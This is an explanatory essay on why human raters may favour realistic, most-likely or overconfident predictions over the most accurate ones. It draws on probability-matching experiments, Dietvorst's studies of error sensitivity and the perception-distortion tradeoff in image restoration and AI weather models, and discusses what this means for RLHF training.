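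Comparing the strategies beforehand helped early on. In the first 50 rolls, students who had compared them predicted the more common colour 83% of the time, against 77% for those who hadn't. By the end, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Raters who never learn how the forecasts turned out would benefit only from the comparison.

People can also discover the better strategy without anyone describing it, but it takes them a long time. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, paid people for correct predictions and told them after every 50 predictions how many the best strategy would have got right. In an experiment with 300 predictions, 6 of 16 people chose the likelier outcome at least 50 times in a row. With 1,800 predictions, 8 of 12 people did, so even long practice did not lead everyone to the better strategy. Both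 groups were small.

Larger payments seem to matter less. In the second cups experiment, some students played for 25 cents a guess and others for a dollar, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

Ability matters more. West and Stanovich found that students who maximized reported higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, than those who matched. Koehler and James used a test of three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think of 10.

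In the first cups experiment, 17 of the 23 students who solved all three puzzles chose the more common colour every time, compared with 2 of the 18 who solved none. The gap narrowed when students compared Mike and John, as 11 of those 18 then recognised that Mike would earn more. But in the second experiment, when students compared the strategies before playing, only 8 of the 18 who solved no puzzles picked the better one, compared with 24 of the 28 who solved all three. Koehler and James warn that these groups are small, but if the result holds up, comparing strategies is not much help on its own to the people most inclined to match.

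### Are matchers looking for a pattern?

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, argue that people match probabilities because they search for patterns even in random sequences. If the colours did follow a repeating pattern, someone who found it could be right every time, and would predict green exactly as often as it appeared. Always predicting green would then be the worse strategy.

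To test this, Gaissmaier and Schooler had people predict a random sequence and then, without warning, one with a pattern. People who had matched in the random half were more likely to find the pattern than people who had maximized. This shows that matchers are good at finding patterns, but not that they matched because they were looking for patterns.

Koehler and James used their marble game to test whether people match because they look for patterns. Half of the students saw the 40 draws one by one, and the other half learned only the totals. Half then guessed each of the next 20 draws, and half just said how many times they would guess each colour. Students who both saw and gave only totals could neither spot a pattern nor use one, yet they matched as much as everyone else. In the version with imaginary money, exact matching was most common in this group.

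Koehler and James also point out that someone can keep predicting green while watching for a pattern, and lose nothing by it. They concede that people maximize more when a sequence switches colours often, which makes it look more random, and that this finding favours the pattern account. Studies that occupy people's attention with a second task have given mixed results. One found less matching, as the pattern account predicts, and another found no difference.

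Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, in *Maximizing as satisficing*, repeated the two-part test with 81 individuals and 27 groups of three. Matchers were slightly better at finding the pattern, but the difference could have been due to chance. The group discussions showed that looking for patterns is very common, since all 27 groups tried to analyse the sequence. They also showed that maximizing isn't always the more thoughtful choice. Near the end of the half that had a pattern, seven groups were still trying to choose the more common outcome every time, and they did worse as a result.

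These experiments suggest that many people look for patterns, but that people match probabilities even when they can't look for patterns. The pattern account may still matter for raters, because real forecasts, unlike dice, can contain information that makes an unusual prediction right.

### Why the die experiment came out differently

Fei and Dietvorst told people exactly how two methods would predict the roll of a seven-sided die, and 58% still chose the method that guessed a random number over the one that always guessed 4. People didn't have to come up with the better method themselves, so strategy availability can't explain that choice. The task differed from the cups game in several ways, and researchers have tested some of those differences.

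One difference is that people predicted a single roll in the die experiment and ten hiding places in the cups game. But in the experiments with different games, people matched less when they considered one event at a time. Predicting a single roll should therefore have made the fixed guess more popular in the die experiment, which makes the two results harder to reconcile.

The number of possible outcomes also differed. Rubinstein (2002) had students guess the colours of five cards from a deck with four colours, of which green was the most common. In classes of 50 and 74 students, 42% and 38% guessed green for all five cards, and about 30% matched their guesses to the proportions of the colours in the deck. Having more than two outcomes evidently doesn't stop people from finding the best strategy, at least when one outcome is likelier than the rest. However, these students made their own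 guesses rather than choosing between strategies described to them.

The payment rule differed too. Players of the cups game earned money only for exactly correct predictions, whereas the bonus in the die experiment shrank with each unit of error. Fei and Dietvorst varied this rule in a later experiment, in which 802 people chose between two prediction methods 20 times and saw the results each time. One method was to roll a die with two extra 4s. The other was either to roll an ordinary seven-sided die, which resembled the event more closely, or to always guess 6, which resembled it less closely.

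When only exact guesses earned money, all the methods were equally good, and people leaned towards the one that copied the event more closely. When payment depended on how close the guess was, the die with extra 4s was the best choice, with an average error of 2.16 against 2.29 for each of the other two. People chose it more often under this rule, but copying influenced them about as much as it did under the first. Over the 20 rounds they gave more weight to accuracy and about the same weight to copying. The payment rule therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, this experiment never offered the best fixed guess, 4.

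The stakes were also very different. Choosing the better strategy was worth an average of $1.20 in the dollar version of the cups game and less than 2 cents in the original die experiment. The 25-cent version of the cups game, where it was worth 30 cents, gave the same results as the dollar version, but nobody has tried the game for pennies.

The most likely explanation is that people could easily see why the better strategy was better in the cups game, but not in the die experiment. In the cups game, green is more likely than red, so guessing green is the better bet each time. On a fair seven-sided die, 4 is no more likely than any other number. Guessing 4 earns more only because it is never more than three away from the result, and people have to work that out. Tversky and Kahneman's bettors may have had the same difficulty with the longer sequence of colours.

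This can't be the whole explanation, because in Fei's follow-up about 40% of the people who could name the best-paying number had still chosen the worse method. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, for example by loading the die so that 4 was also the most likely number.

### When raters can't see the strategy

The students who compared Mike with John knew the odds and saw each man's whole strategy, but raters often see only one prediction from each model. Suppose one model always forecasts sun and another forecasts rain at random on 30% of days. If raters compare the forecasts one day at a time, the models will agree on 70% of days, and raters won't be able to tell them apart on those days. On the other days, raters will see "sun" next to "rain", and anyone who knows that sun is likelier can choose it without thinking about strategies. If raters know the odds, single-day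 comparisons should therefore penalize matching.

But a rater who sees a forecast of rain in a sunny month may assume that the forecaster knows something about that day. This is reasonable, since a good forecaster sometimes has grounds for predicting rain, whereas nobody could assume it about the cups, because a die roll determined where the coins went. The random forecast benefits from looking informed, especially if the model adds a plausible reason, such as an approaching front. A record of many forecasts and their outcomes would show that the model's rain forecasts came true only 30% of the time, but a rater can't learn that from a single pair of answers.

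## The case that raters apply a different measure of error

When an answer is a number, the most likely value often differs from the value with the smallest average error. A rater who prefers the most likely value may understand this but care more about being exactly right than about the size of an error. Dietvorst (2025) argues for this view in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, which reports 16 online studies. He proposes that people typically have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the first unit of error bothers them most.

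### A penalty that flattens out

Dietvorst illustrates the idea with the penalty e^α, where e is the size of the error and α is a positive number that controls how the penalty grows. When α is 2, this is squared error. When α is 1, every unit of error adds the same penalty. When α is below 1, each extra unit adds less than the one before. For example, if α is 0.5, errors of 1, 4 and 9 receive penalties of 1, 2 and 3. As α approaches zero, all misses receive about the same penalty whatever their size, and only exact answers avoid it.

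His random number generator has a mean of 3.2, a median of 4 and a mode of 5. One set of 35 outcomes with these figures has three 0s, four 1s, four 2s, six 3s, eight 4s and ten 5s. The table shows how the three predictions perform on these outcomes.

| | Predict 3.2 | Predict 4 | Predict 5 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being exactly right | 0% | 23% | 29% | 5 |
| Expected penalty, α = 2 | 2.67 | 3.31 | 5.91 | 3.2 |
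| Expected penalty, α = 1 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 4 |
| Expected penalty, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 4 |
| Expected penalty, α = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5 |

As α falls from 3 to 1.5, the best prediction rises from 3.01 to 3.32. It is 4 when α is 1, stays there until α falls to about 2/9, and then jumps to 5. Predicting 5 instead of 4 raises the chance of an exact hit by about six percentage points but makes the average miss 31% larger.

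When α is below 1, the best prediction is always a value that can actually occur. As the prediction moves from 4 to 5, its distance from each possible outcome changes at a steady rate, because no outcome lies in between. The penalty for each outcome therefore follows a concave curve, like part of an arch, and so does the weighted sum of the penalties. Such a curve is lowest at one of its ends, so either 4 or 5 gives a lower sum than every number between them.

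The same holds for a day with a 70% chance of sun, if sun counts as 1 and rain as 0. Predicting 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for predicting 1. But when α is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.63 for predicting 0.7 and only 0.30 for predicting 1. So a rater with diminishing sensitivity will reject a prediction of 0.7 here, or of 2.4 children, even without judging by resemblance.

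### Choosing the likeliest value

One of Dietvorst's studies resembles a rater's task. He showed 250 people how many spotted petals the flowers in a garden had. The distribution had the same mean, median and mode as his example. Three models predicted the next flower, and people chose a model after seeing all three predictions. The model that predicted 5 got 60.8% of the choices, the one that predicted 4 got 26%, and the one that predicted 3.2 got 13.2%. If people chose in these proportions when comparing two answers at a time, a reward model would score 5 about 0.8 higher than 4 and 1.5 higher than 3.2.

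In four other studies, about 250 people each saw a distribution and made their own prediction of the next value. The last column shows how low α must be for the mode to be the best prediction.

| What people predicted | Mean | Median | Mode | Share predicting a mode | α must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted petals on a flower | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 68% | 0.22 |
| Departure time of a flight | 6:18 | 6:13 | 6:10 | 41% | 0.80 |
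| Lunches an employee buys in a week | 2.4 | 2 | 0 and 5 | 61% | 0.59 |
| Stars in a product review | 3.9 | 4 | 5 | 63% | 0.94 |

The lunch question is the most striking because someone who predicts 0 is off by 5 whenever the answer is 5. Dietvorst did not pay for accuracy in these studies because any payment rule would have favoured a particular answer.

In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen used distributions in which the most likely values were in the middle, and people preferred to predict those values. People therefore do not seem to be drawn to extreme values as such.

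Confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because people who were better with numbers predicted the mode more often. On the lunch question, 5 of the 15 people who got none of three numeracy questions right predicted a mode, compared with 85 of the 122 who got all three right. For the product reviews, the figures were 2 of 7 and 76 of 112. This fits the cups game, where the students who solved the most puzzles were the most likely to bet on the more probable colour every time.

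Dietvorst also tested whether people predict only values that can occur. About 500 people saw 27 ratings by a restaurant reviewer and predicted the next one, choosing from a list that ran from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Half of them saw a reviewer who gave only whole stars, and 94.9% of this group predicted a whole number. The others saw the same ratings shifted by half a star, and 86.1% of them predicted a half-star value. This means people were avoiding impossible ratings rather than fractions. However, most people chose the most common rating, which is always a possible one, so the study is weaker evidence about people who would otherwise have chosen an average.

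### How much the larger misses matter

Dietvorst measured sensitivity to error directly by asking people how happy they would be with predictions that missed by zero to five petals. On a nine-point scale, the average rating fell by 2.3 points between a perfect prediction and a miss of one, and by less than a point for each further petal. In a study with a six-sided die, people rated how happy someone called Jim would be with his bet. Ratings fell by 5.25 points for the first unit of error and by no more than 0.2 for any later unit. About half of the people in the die study reported only one drop in happiness, nearly always at the first unit, apparently because they saw the bet as simply won or lost.

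The large majorities in the studies with payments are harder to interpret than they seem. In one study, 502 people watched two models make nine predictions each, saw the correct answers, and chose a model to make one more prediction for money. The first model was exactly right six times and missed by 3, 7 and 11. The second was never exactly right, but never missed by more than 7. Dietvorst paid people $1.21 minus a cent for each unit of squared error, so the first model earned an average of $1.01 and the second $1.07. Even so, 87% chose the first model.

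That choice cost them money, but diminishing sensitivity to error isn't needed to explain it. The popular model also had the smaller average miss, 2.3 against 3.2, so someone who counted every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. The same is true of a similar study, where 87% chose a model that was perfect eight times out of nine and wrong by nine once. These results show that people don't judge by squared error, but they don't show that people would accept a larger average miss to get more exact hits.

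Few people chose a model with a chance of being perfect when its average error was much larger. Dietvorst gave 504 people a choice between a model that was always off by 1 and a model that was perfect in two of ten predictions, off by 4 in four and off by 8 in four. Both paid the same on average, and 92% chose the model that was always off by 1. Only someone with α below 0.128 would prefer the other model.

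These figures are hard to fit with a single penalty function. Preferring 5 to 4 in the petal study requires an α below about 0.22, while preferring the model that was always off by one requires an α above 0.128. If the two groups of people were alike, at least half of them would need an α in the narrow range between those values. Replacing the formula with three grades (right, close and wrong) doesn't help much, because a close miss would then have to be between 75% and 80% as bad as a wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that many people in the petal study thought they were being asked which number was most likely. Dietvorst accepts that this may have happened when people made predictions without a stated goal, and he uses e^α only as an illustration.

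A study with a "number machine" gives better evidence, because it kept the average error the same across models. The machine combined three inputs and then added or subtracted 1 at random. One group saw a model that ignored the random step, so it was always off by one. Another group saw a model that guessed the random step, so half of its predictions were perfect and half were off by two. After 20 practice rounds, people chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for a bonus that fell by 10 cents for each unit of error. The model was chosen by 36% of the group whose model was always off by one and 51% of the group whose model guessed.

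Guessing the random step doubles the expected squared error, from 1 to 2, just as copying the scatter of students' marks did in the earlier example. But here people had a reason to like the noisy predictions, because half the predictions were exactly right. Nobody had told these people that the model guessed, so it is less likely that they liked the predictions because the method copied the process.

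The noisier model also helped its users somewhat. Only 11 of the 501 people had outperformed the model they saw during practice, so most of those who relied on their own predictions could expect to earn less. A prediction with a larger squared error can therefore leave people better off if they would ignore a more accurate one.

### Precise and definite forecasts

People often judge forecasts by how specific they are as well as how accurate. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates in three studies and found that people traded accuracy against informativeness. One question gave two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Although participants knew the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred the narrower range, which excludes it.

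Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measure a range's error by dividing the distance between its midpoint and the truth by its width. If the true value is 159, the midpoint of the range 140 to 150 is off by 14 and the width is 10, which gives an error of 1.4. The range 50 to 300 has an error of only 0.06. On this measure the wide range is far more accurate, and people preferred the narrow one because it was more informative. But the midpoints, 145 and 175, are almost equally far from 159, so people who looked only at closeness would have seen little difference in accuracy.

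Precision can also count against an estimate. A range of 130 to 132 misses the UN figure by 14 times its own width, compared with about 1.5 times for 120 to 140, and Yaniv and Foster expect people to judge the narrower range more harshly for that reason. People can apply this penalty only if they know the answer. Yaniv and Foster point out that people can see how informative a forecast is as soon as they hear it but usually learn its accuracy later, so raters who judge an AI forecast before the event can see its precision but not its error.

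People who make estimates behave as if they knew that raters value precision. In the 1997 experiments, 43 people gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. Their ranges contained the correct answer 43% of the time, and a typical person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little, even though they were free to be vaguer. When they were allowed to say "don't know", they could avoid giving such answers.

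People show the same pattern when they choose advisers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave precise estimates, and preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they had no easy way to check accuracy. But Dietvorst cites work in which people preferred a range to a single number for time estimates, probably because a range is more likely to be right.

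For probabilities, being close to 0% or 100% is the equivalent of being precise. Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen asked in 2001 why a forecast of 90% seems better than one of 70%, and argued that people want definite predictions. A different measure of error would produce the same preference. Suppose it rains on 70% of a certain kind of day, and a forecaster's error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 100% if it rains and 0% if it doesn't.

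| Forecast | Average squared error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast scores best under squared error. But a rater who counts each percentage point of error equally, or who has diminishing sensitivity to error, will prefer the forecaster who claims to be certain. Such raters would train a model to overstate its probabilities even if they knew exactly how often it rained.

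### Bold forecasts and the wording of a prediction

A bold prediction is one that is unlikely to come true by luck. McKenzie and Amin (2002), in *When wrong predictions provide more support than right ones*, found that people often regard a bold prediction that fails as better support for a forecaster than a timid one that succeeds. They argue that this can be rational, and that the same reasoning may explain results such as Yaniv and Foster's.

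Suppose share prices change by less than 10% in four years out of five. A forecaster who knows nothing can predict a change of less than 10% and be right 80% of the time. Even if an expert would always be right, a correct prediction is only 1.25 times as likely from an expert as from an ignorant forecaster. Suppose another forecaster predicts a rise of 20%, and prices rise by 17%. If an expert would come that close half the time and an ignorant forecaster once in 25 times, this near miss is 12.5 times as likely from an expert as from an ignorant forecaster.

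So a person deciding whom to trust next year can reasonably prefer the forecaster who was wrong. But this argument works only once the result is known. Until then, a bold forecast is no evidence of skill, and rewarding it would encourage a model to make bold forecasts whether or not it had grounds for them.

People also give extra credit to a numerical prediction that gets the category right, such as who wins. In an experiment with 164 people, one pundit predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points and another that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. People preferred the first pundit, who was wrong by 6 points, to the second, who was wrong by only 4. That is sensible if they only wanted to know who would win. But in a simulation with professional forecasts of American football, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who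 had come closer on the margin.

Some judgments don't fit any measure of error. In another experiment, 112 people read about a student's prediction for a football game between two universities. Half read that the student gave University B a 30% chance of winning, and the other half read that the student gave University A a 70% chance. These are the same prediction, because one of the teams had to win. When B won, 21% of the first group and 52% of the second called the prediction wrong.

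The wording can even lead people to prefer a worse forecast. In another experiment, one analyst gave a company an 80% chance of going public, while another gave it a 15% chance of not going public. The company did not go public. The first analyst had given that outcome a 20% chance and so did slightly better, but 56 of 85 people said the second analyst had made the better predictions. People with higher numeracy scores were less likely to make this mistake.

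A measure of error gives the same score to two wordings of the same prediction. If raters score the two wordings differently, they are partly judging whether the words match the outcome, which is closer to judging by resemblance than to applying an unusual measure of error.

### Which realistic answers this view can explain

Diminishing sensitivity explains why people like single predictions that could come true. A forecast that a football team will win by 3 points looks more realistic than a forecast of 2.48, and it is also much more likely to be exactly right. Someone who chooses it may not be committing a fallacy, and they are correct if only exact hits matter. When experimenters ask a rater to choose between a typical value and an average, they can't tell from the choice whether the rater judged by resemblance or by the chance of an exact hit.

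This view does not explain why raters would prefer a realistic set of predictions, such as seven sunny days and three rainy ones in the ten-day weather example. Each day's forecast there is either right or wrong, so the error is always 0 or 1, and the all-sun forecast is better for every α. With the barometer, the best predictions under squared error were 0.85 and 0.55, while a rater with diminishing sensitivity would want "sun" on both kinds of day. Each forecast would then look more like a real day, but the set would look less like a real run of days because it would include no rain.

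Diminishing sensitivity also doesn't explain the result for the seven-sided die, where the fixed guess of 4 was at least as good as a random number under every penalty that rises with error. But it may have indirectly led people to choose the random number. The study of Jim's happiness suggests that half of the people see a bet on a die as either won or lost. If so, those people would think the two methods equally good, and even a slight preference for the method that resembled the die could decide their choice. Fei and Dietvorst found such a preference when they paid only for exact guesses.

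### When exact hits matter and when large misses do

*People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes Dietvorst's journal, suggests that people may judge AI tools by a different standard from the one used to build them. That mismatch applies to a forecasting program that minimizes squared error. With RLHF, the raters' standard becomes part of the training, so the risk is that the model adopts that standard for tasks where it is the wrong one. None of Dietvorst's studies involved AI-written text, and his participants usually saw the distribution of outcomes or a record of results, which raters may not have.

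Many questions people ask a language model have answers that are either right or wrong, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, the name of a drug, the date of a court hearing or the final line of a calculation. A near miss is of little use here, so raters who favour the most likely answer are rewarding what the user needs, and an average of the possible answers would be useless.

Large errors matter more when the harm grows faster than the error. A forecast of a flood's height that is 10 centimetres too low may make no difference, while one that is a metre too low can put people in danger. The same goes for estimates of a medicine's dose, the demand on a power grid or the cash a company will need next month. A model trained to give the most likely value here would often be exactly right, but its errors would sometimes be larger than the user could tolerate.

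The best answer from the same distribution can also depend on what the user needs it for. In Dietvorst's flight data, the plane most often left at 6:10, but the mean departure time was about 6:18 because a few flights were very late. Someone guessing tomorrow's departure time for fun would do best with 6:10. A passenger who must not miss the flight needs to know how early it might leave, which none of the three averages shows. An airline planning crew hours for all 63 flights needs the mean, because using 6:10 for each one would leave out almost nine hours of delay in total.

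Dietvorst suggests that people may care more about average performance when they think about many predictions at once. Raters usually judge one answer at a time, but developers use the raters' choices to train a model that will answer the same kind of question for many people.

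## The case that realism is worth some loss of accuracy

A person planning for floods may learn more from a realistic map of one possible storm than from the map with the smallest expected squared error. That second map is an average of all possible storms, so it can show light rain across a whole county when forecasters expect a downpour somewhere in it. Raters who prefer the realistic map would be giving up some accuracy for information they need.

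This view assumes that accuracy and realism conflict, and that realism is useful. Mathematicians have proved that the conflict exists. Whether realism is useful depends on how people use the details.

### Why no method can have both in full

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied programs that restore damaged images, for example by sharpening a blurred photograph. Such a program has a distortion, which is its average error against the original images, and a perceptual quality, which is how natural its images look, whatever the originals showed. To define perceptual quality, Blau and Michaeli imagine a judge who sees one image at a time, half of them real and half restored, and says which kind each one is. The best possible judge is right with probability

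1/2 + d/2

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and restored images, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. When d is 0, the judge can only guess. A program that always returned the same beautiful photograph would fail this test because real photographs vary.

The most accurate predictions can be unrealistic, as a small example shows. In it, the true value is −1, 0 or 1, and a forecaster sees it with random noise added. The best prediction under squared error is a weighted average such as 0.3, which is never the true value. A forecaster who wants to be exactly right as often as possible will instead predict the most likely of the three values. But if −1 and 1 are each sufficiently more common than 0, the most likely value is never 0, whatever the forecaster sees. Each prediction is then realistic on its own, but the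 whole set contains no zeros, just as the all-sun forecast contains no rain.

Changing the measure of error would not remove the conflict between accuracy and realism. Suppose we consider every method whose average error is below some limit and pick the most realistic one. If we lower the limit, we have fewer methods to pick from, so the best available realism can only stay the same or get worse. Blau and Michaeli prove this for any measure of error. They also prove that, for the usual measures of realism, the tradeoff is steepest at its two ends. If a method is already very accurate or very realistic, improving that quality a little more means losing a lot of the other.

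They then compared 16 programs that enlarge small images, and none was both highly accurate and highly realistic. Among the best programs, the more accurate ones produced less natural images. But programs far from the limit could improve in both respects, so a rater who prefers the more realistic of two outputs isn't necessarily giving up accuracy.

### How much accuracy realism costs

Blau and Michaeli prove that a method can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible squared error. One such method, posterior sampling, picks an outcome at random according to each outcome's probability given the evidence. It always doubles the smallest possible error, for the same reason that copying the scatter of students' marks did in the earlier example.

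Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact cost of each degree of realism:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*

D* is the smallest possible squared error. P is the distance between the distribution of the predictions and the distribution of the outcomes, so it is 0 when the predictions are perfectly realistic. P* is that distance for the most accurate predictions. Freirich and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate it, we match the values in one distribution with values in the other so that the average squared gap is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average.

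Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best predictions also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. By the formula given earlier, the best predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6. Their variance is 0.36, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.64. For two bell curves with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, here 0.4. Perfect realism therefore adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the expected squared error, raising it to 0.80. A forecaster can achieve it simply by dividing each of the best predictions by 0.6.

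The last column of the table applies Blau and Michaeli's formula for the judge to single predictions.

| Method | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Best judge's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Best prediction | 0.6 | 0.64 | 62% |
| Best prediction, stretched halfway | 0.8 | 0.68 | 55% |
| Best prediction, stretched fully | 1 | 0.80 | 50% |
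| Random plausible outcome (posterior sampling) | 1 | 1.28 | 50% |
| Random outcome, ignoring the evidence | 1 | 2.00 | 50% |

Going halfway to perfect realism raises the error by only 6%, and going all the way raises it by 25%. A rater who mildly prefers realism would therefore do little harm in this case. Posterior sampling doubles the error and looks no more realistic than the stretched predictions. Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling is often not the best method. It is best when the evidence fully determines some features of the outcome and gives no information about the others, which they think is rare in practice.

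In the ten-day weather forecast, the evidence doesn't help predict which days will be rainy. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) gives a formula that covers this case, for events with two outcomes. If the rarer outcome has probability p, a perfectly realistic forecaster with no information about individual cases is wrong at least 2p(1 − p) of the time. For a 30% chance of rain this is 42%, the same error rate as probability matching. So people who match probabilities lose as little accuracy as a realistic forecast allows, though they are still wrong 12 percentage points more often than if they always predicted no rain.

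Realism sacrifices less accuracy when the forecaster has more information. In the earlier barometer example, the chance of sun is 85% on half the days and 55% on the other half. A forecaster who predicts rain on 60% of the less promising days, and sun on all other days, predicts rain 30% of the time overall, which is how often it rains. This forecaster is right on 67% of days, only three points below one who always predicts sun. A forecaster who draws each day's weather at random, using that day's own probability, is right on 62.5% of days.

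### Storms in slightly the wrong place

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of five districts, each equally likely, and leave the others dry. A sharp forecast puts all the rain in one district, which is the wrong one four times out of five. When it is wrong, it has a squared error of 100 in the district the storm hit and another 100 in the district where rain was forecast, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its expected total error is therefore 160. A blurred forecast of 2 mm everywhere always has a total error of 80, and a forecast of no rain always has 100.

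Changing the penalty function doesn't help the sharp forecast much. If each district's penalty depends only on the size of its error, the sharp forecast incurs the penalty for a 10 mm error 1.6 times on average, while the forecast of no rain always incurs it once. So even a rater with diminishing sensitivity to error should prefer the forecast of no rain, as long as they add up the errors district by district. Anyone who prefers the sharp forecast to that one must care about something else, such as knowing that heavy rain is coming and how heavy it will be.

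Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) show in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* how the double penalty affects AI weather models, which developers usually train to minimize squared error. For weather patterns of each size, the squared error depends on how strong the predicted patterns are and how well they line up with the real ones. Misplaced patterns add less error if they are weak, so a model learns to weaken patterns it can't place accurately.

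Subich and colleagues changed the error measure so that a model no longer gains by doing this, then used it to retrain Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast lost a quarter of the real energy in patterns as large as about 1,250 km across, while the retrained model kept realistic detail down to about 160 km. Five days before Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions placed the storm to within about 125 km, but the original made it unrealistically weak. For tropical cyclones that summer, the two predicted position equally well, and the retrained model predicted strength better.

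That is a good case for realism, since users got a better idea of a storm's strength without losing accuracy on its position. However, in longer forecasts the retrained model produced more fine detail than the real atmosphere has. Its training rewards a realistic amount of small-scale weather even when the model can't predict where that weather will be, so users shouldn't rely on the position of every small feature.

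In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and found that every model trained on squared error blurred fine detail, whatever its design. The loss of detail grew with the share of the weather that was unpredictable. The models also underestimated extreme events, and the error grew the further those events were outside the usual range. Smooth forecasts are therefore least useful to people who need warning of extremes.

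### What people choose when they see sharp and blurred versions

*Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential study of photographs, found a strong preference for sharp images. The team built two programs that enlarge an image fourfold. They trained SRResNet to minimize squared error, and SRGAN partly to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. On 100 test photographs, 26 raters gave SRGAN an average of 3.56 out of 5 for quality, SRResNet 2.29 and the original photographs 4.46. Yet SRGAN's accuracy score was 2.4 decibels lower than SRResNet's, or about 75% more squared error.

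These raters scored quality, not faithfulness to the original, so they had no reason to mark down invented details. Ledig and colleagues warn that programs that invent detail may be unsuitable for medicine or surveillance. Experts may still like such images. In *An Application of Generative Adversarial Networks for Super Resolution Medical Imaging* (2019), a radiologist gave a version of SRGAN the best marks on medical images, although its measured accuracy was among the lowest. But this was one person's judgment of the edges in five sets of images.

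*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) presents a DeepMind model that takes the last 20 minutes of rain radar and generates realistic maps of the next 90 minutes. At the UK's Met Office, 56 meteorologists compared its forecasts with those of two other methods, each ranking the forecasts for 20 events by "accuracy and value". They ranked the DeepMind model first 89% of the time for medium rain and 90% for heavy rain.

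One of the other two methods was an AI model that blurred its forecasts. Its 90-minute forecasts had about as much detail as a map made of 16 km squares, compared with 1 km squares in the radar data. Meteorologists called it "too bland", but said it got the extent of the rain right. The other method was PySTEPS, a standard program that moves the existing rain along with the estimated wind and adds random variation. Its maps had as realistic a mixture of large and small features as DeepMind's, but the meteorologists preferred DeepMind's by a wide margin.

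The PySTEPS result suggests that realistic texture wasn't enough to win over the meteorologists, and Ravuri and colleagues say that visual realism did not sway them. In interviews, the meteorologists talked about the rain's location, extent, motion and intensity, which they could check against what actually happened. Raters who judge a forecast before the event can't check these, so a realistic storm in the wrong place looks as good to them as one in the right place.

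When DeepMind's researchers trained the model only to generate maps that two other networks would classify as realistic, its forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that the rain would stay where it was. They got good forecasts by adding a penalty for errors in the average of several generated maps. Training a model on raters' preference for realism, with no check against outcomes, could likewise produce forecasts that are convincing but poor.

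### When the detail is invented

Misplaced leaves hardly matter in a restored image of a forest, but an invented digit on a number plate or shadow on a lung matters a great deal. *Hallucination Score* (Ren et al., 2025) therefore separates invented detail from blur. Under its instructions for scoring restored images, a lack of detail doesn't count as invention.

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, measured how much invention people see in restored photographs when they can compare them with the originals. The researchers restored 90 photographs with each of six methods, and 200 participants rated the results from 1 (no invention) to 5 (severe). They told participants to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise. They then compared the ratings with the usual automatic scores. A standard measure of squared error had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. None of the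 five scores that use only the restored image had a correlation above 0.18, and one was almost exactly zero. In one example, the measure of squared error favoured an image in which a building had become a rock formation.

Those five scores come from programs. People might do better, but a rater who sees only the restored image has the same difficulty, because a well-drawn rock looks natural to anyone who doesn't know it should be a building.

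Ryou and colleagues also developed a way to detect invented details. An AI model writes questions and short answers about the original and the restored image, then estimates how probable each answer is given each image. If an answer about the restored image is much less probable given the original, the restoration has probably added something. These scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, and a faster version reached 0.66. When Ryou and colleagues used the faster version to help train a restoration program, the program invented fewer details and its image quality improved, so at least some of the earlier inventions had not been necessary for realism.

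*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) extends Blau and Michaeli's proof to translation, where accuracy and naturalness conflict in a similar way. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" says that the speaker's teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but leaves out her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. Flamich and colleagues define naturalness across all of a system's translations together, so a system could count as perfectly natural while ignoring the German and printing random English sentences.

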